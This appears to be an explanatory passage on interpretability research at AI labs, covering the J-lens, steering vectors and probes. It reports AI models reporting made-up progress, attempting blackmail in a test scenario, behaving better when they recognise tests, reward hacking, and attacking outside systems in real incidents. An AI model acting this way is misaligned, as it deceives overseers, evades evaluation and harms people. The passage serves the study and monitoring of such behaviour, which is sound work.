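In the review that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them. He suggests running it early in an investigation and treating an interesting reading as some evidence but not proof. He would like more data on how often it gives false positives.

One case that impressed Nanda came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. When the model searched the web for interpretability research, the auditor returned fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported progress it had made up. On the fabricated text, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda says he would not have thought of this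 explanation on a first reading.

He is more cautious about an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail test. The model called the scenario a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. As with other edits tied to words, part of this effect may come from changing what the model writes.

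### Present use at the laboratories

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they learned little from scores for reconstruction and sparsity, because nobody knew what error was low enough to be useful. They now measure progress on practical tasks. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something new only when those fail.

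The main example is Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This simple method was enough to show that the tests no longer measured what they were meant to.

Probes remain the natural choice when a company has to check a large volume of text for a known problem. Google, for example, runs them alongside Gemini. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) described probes that detect reward hacking while the model is still working. In reward hacking, a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task.

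Anthropic's team also turned towards near-term safety work, as Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that the team needs to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
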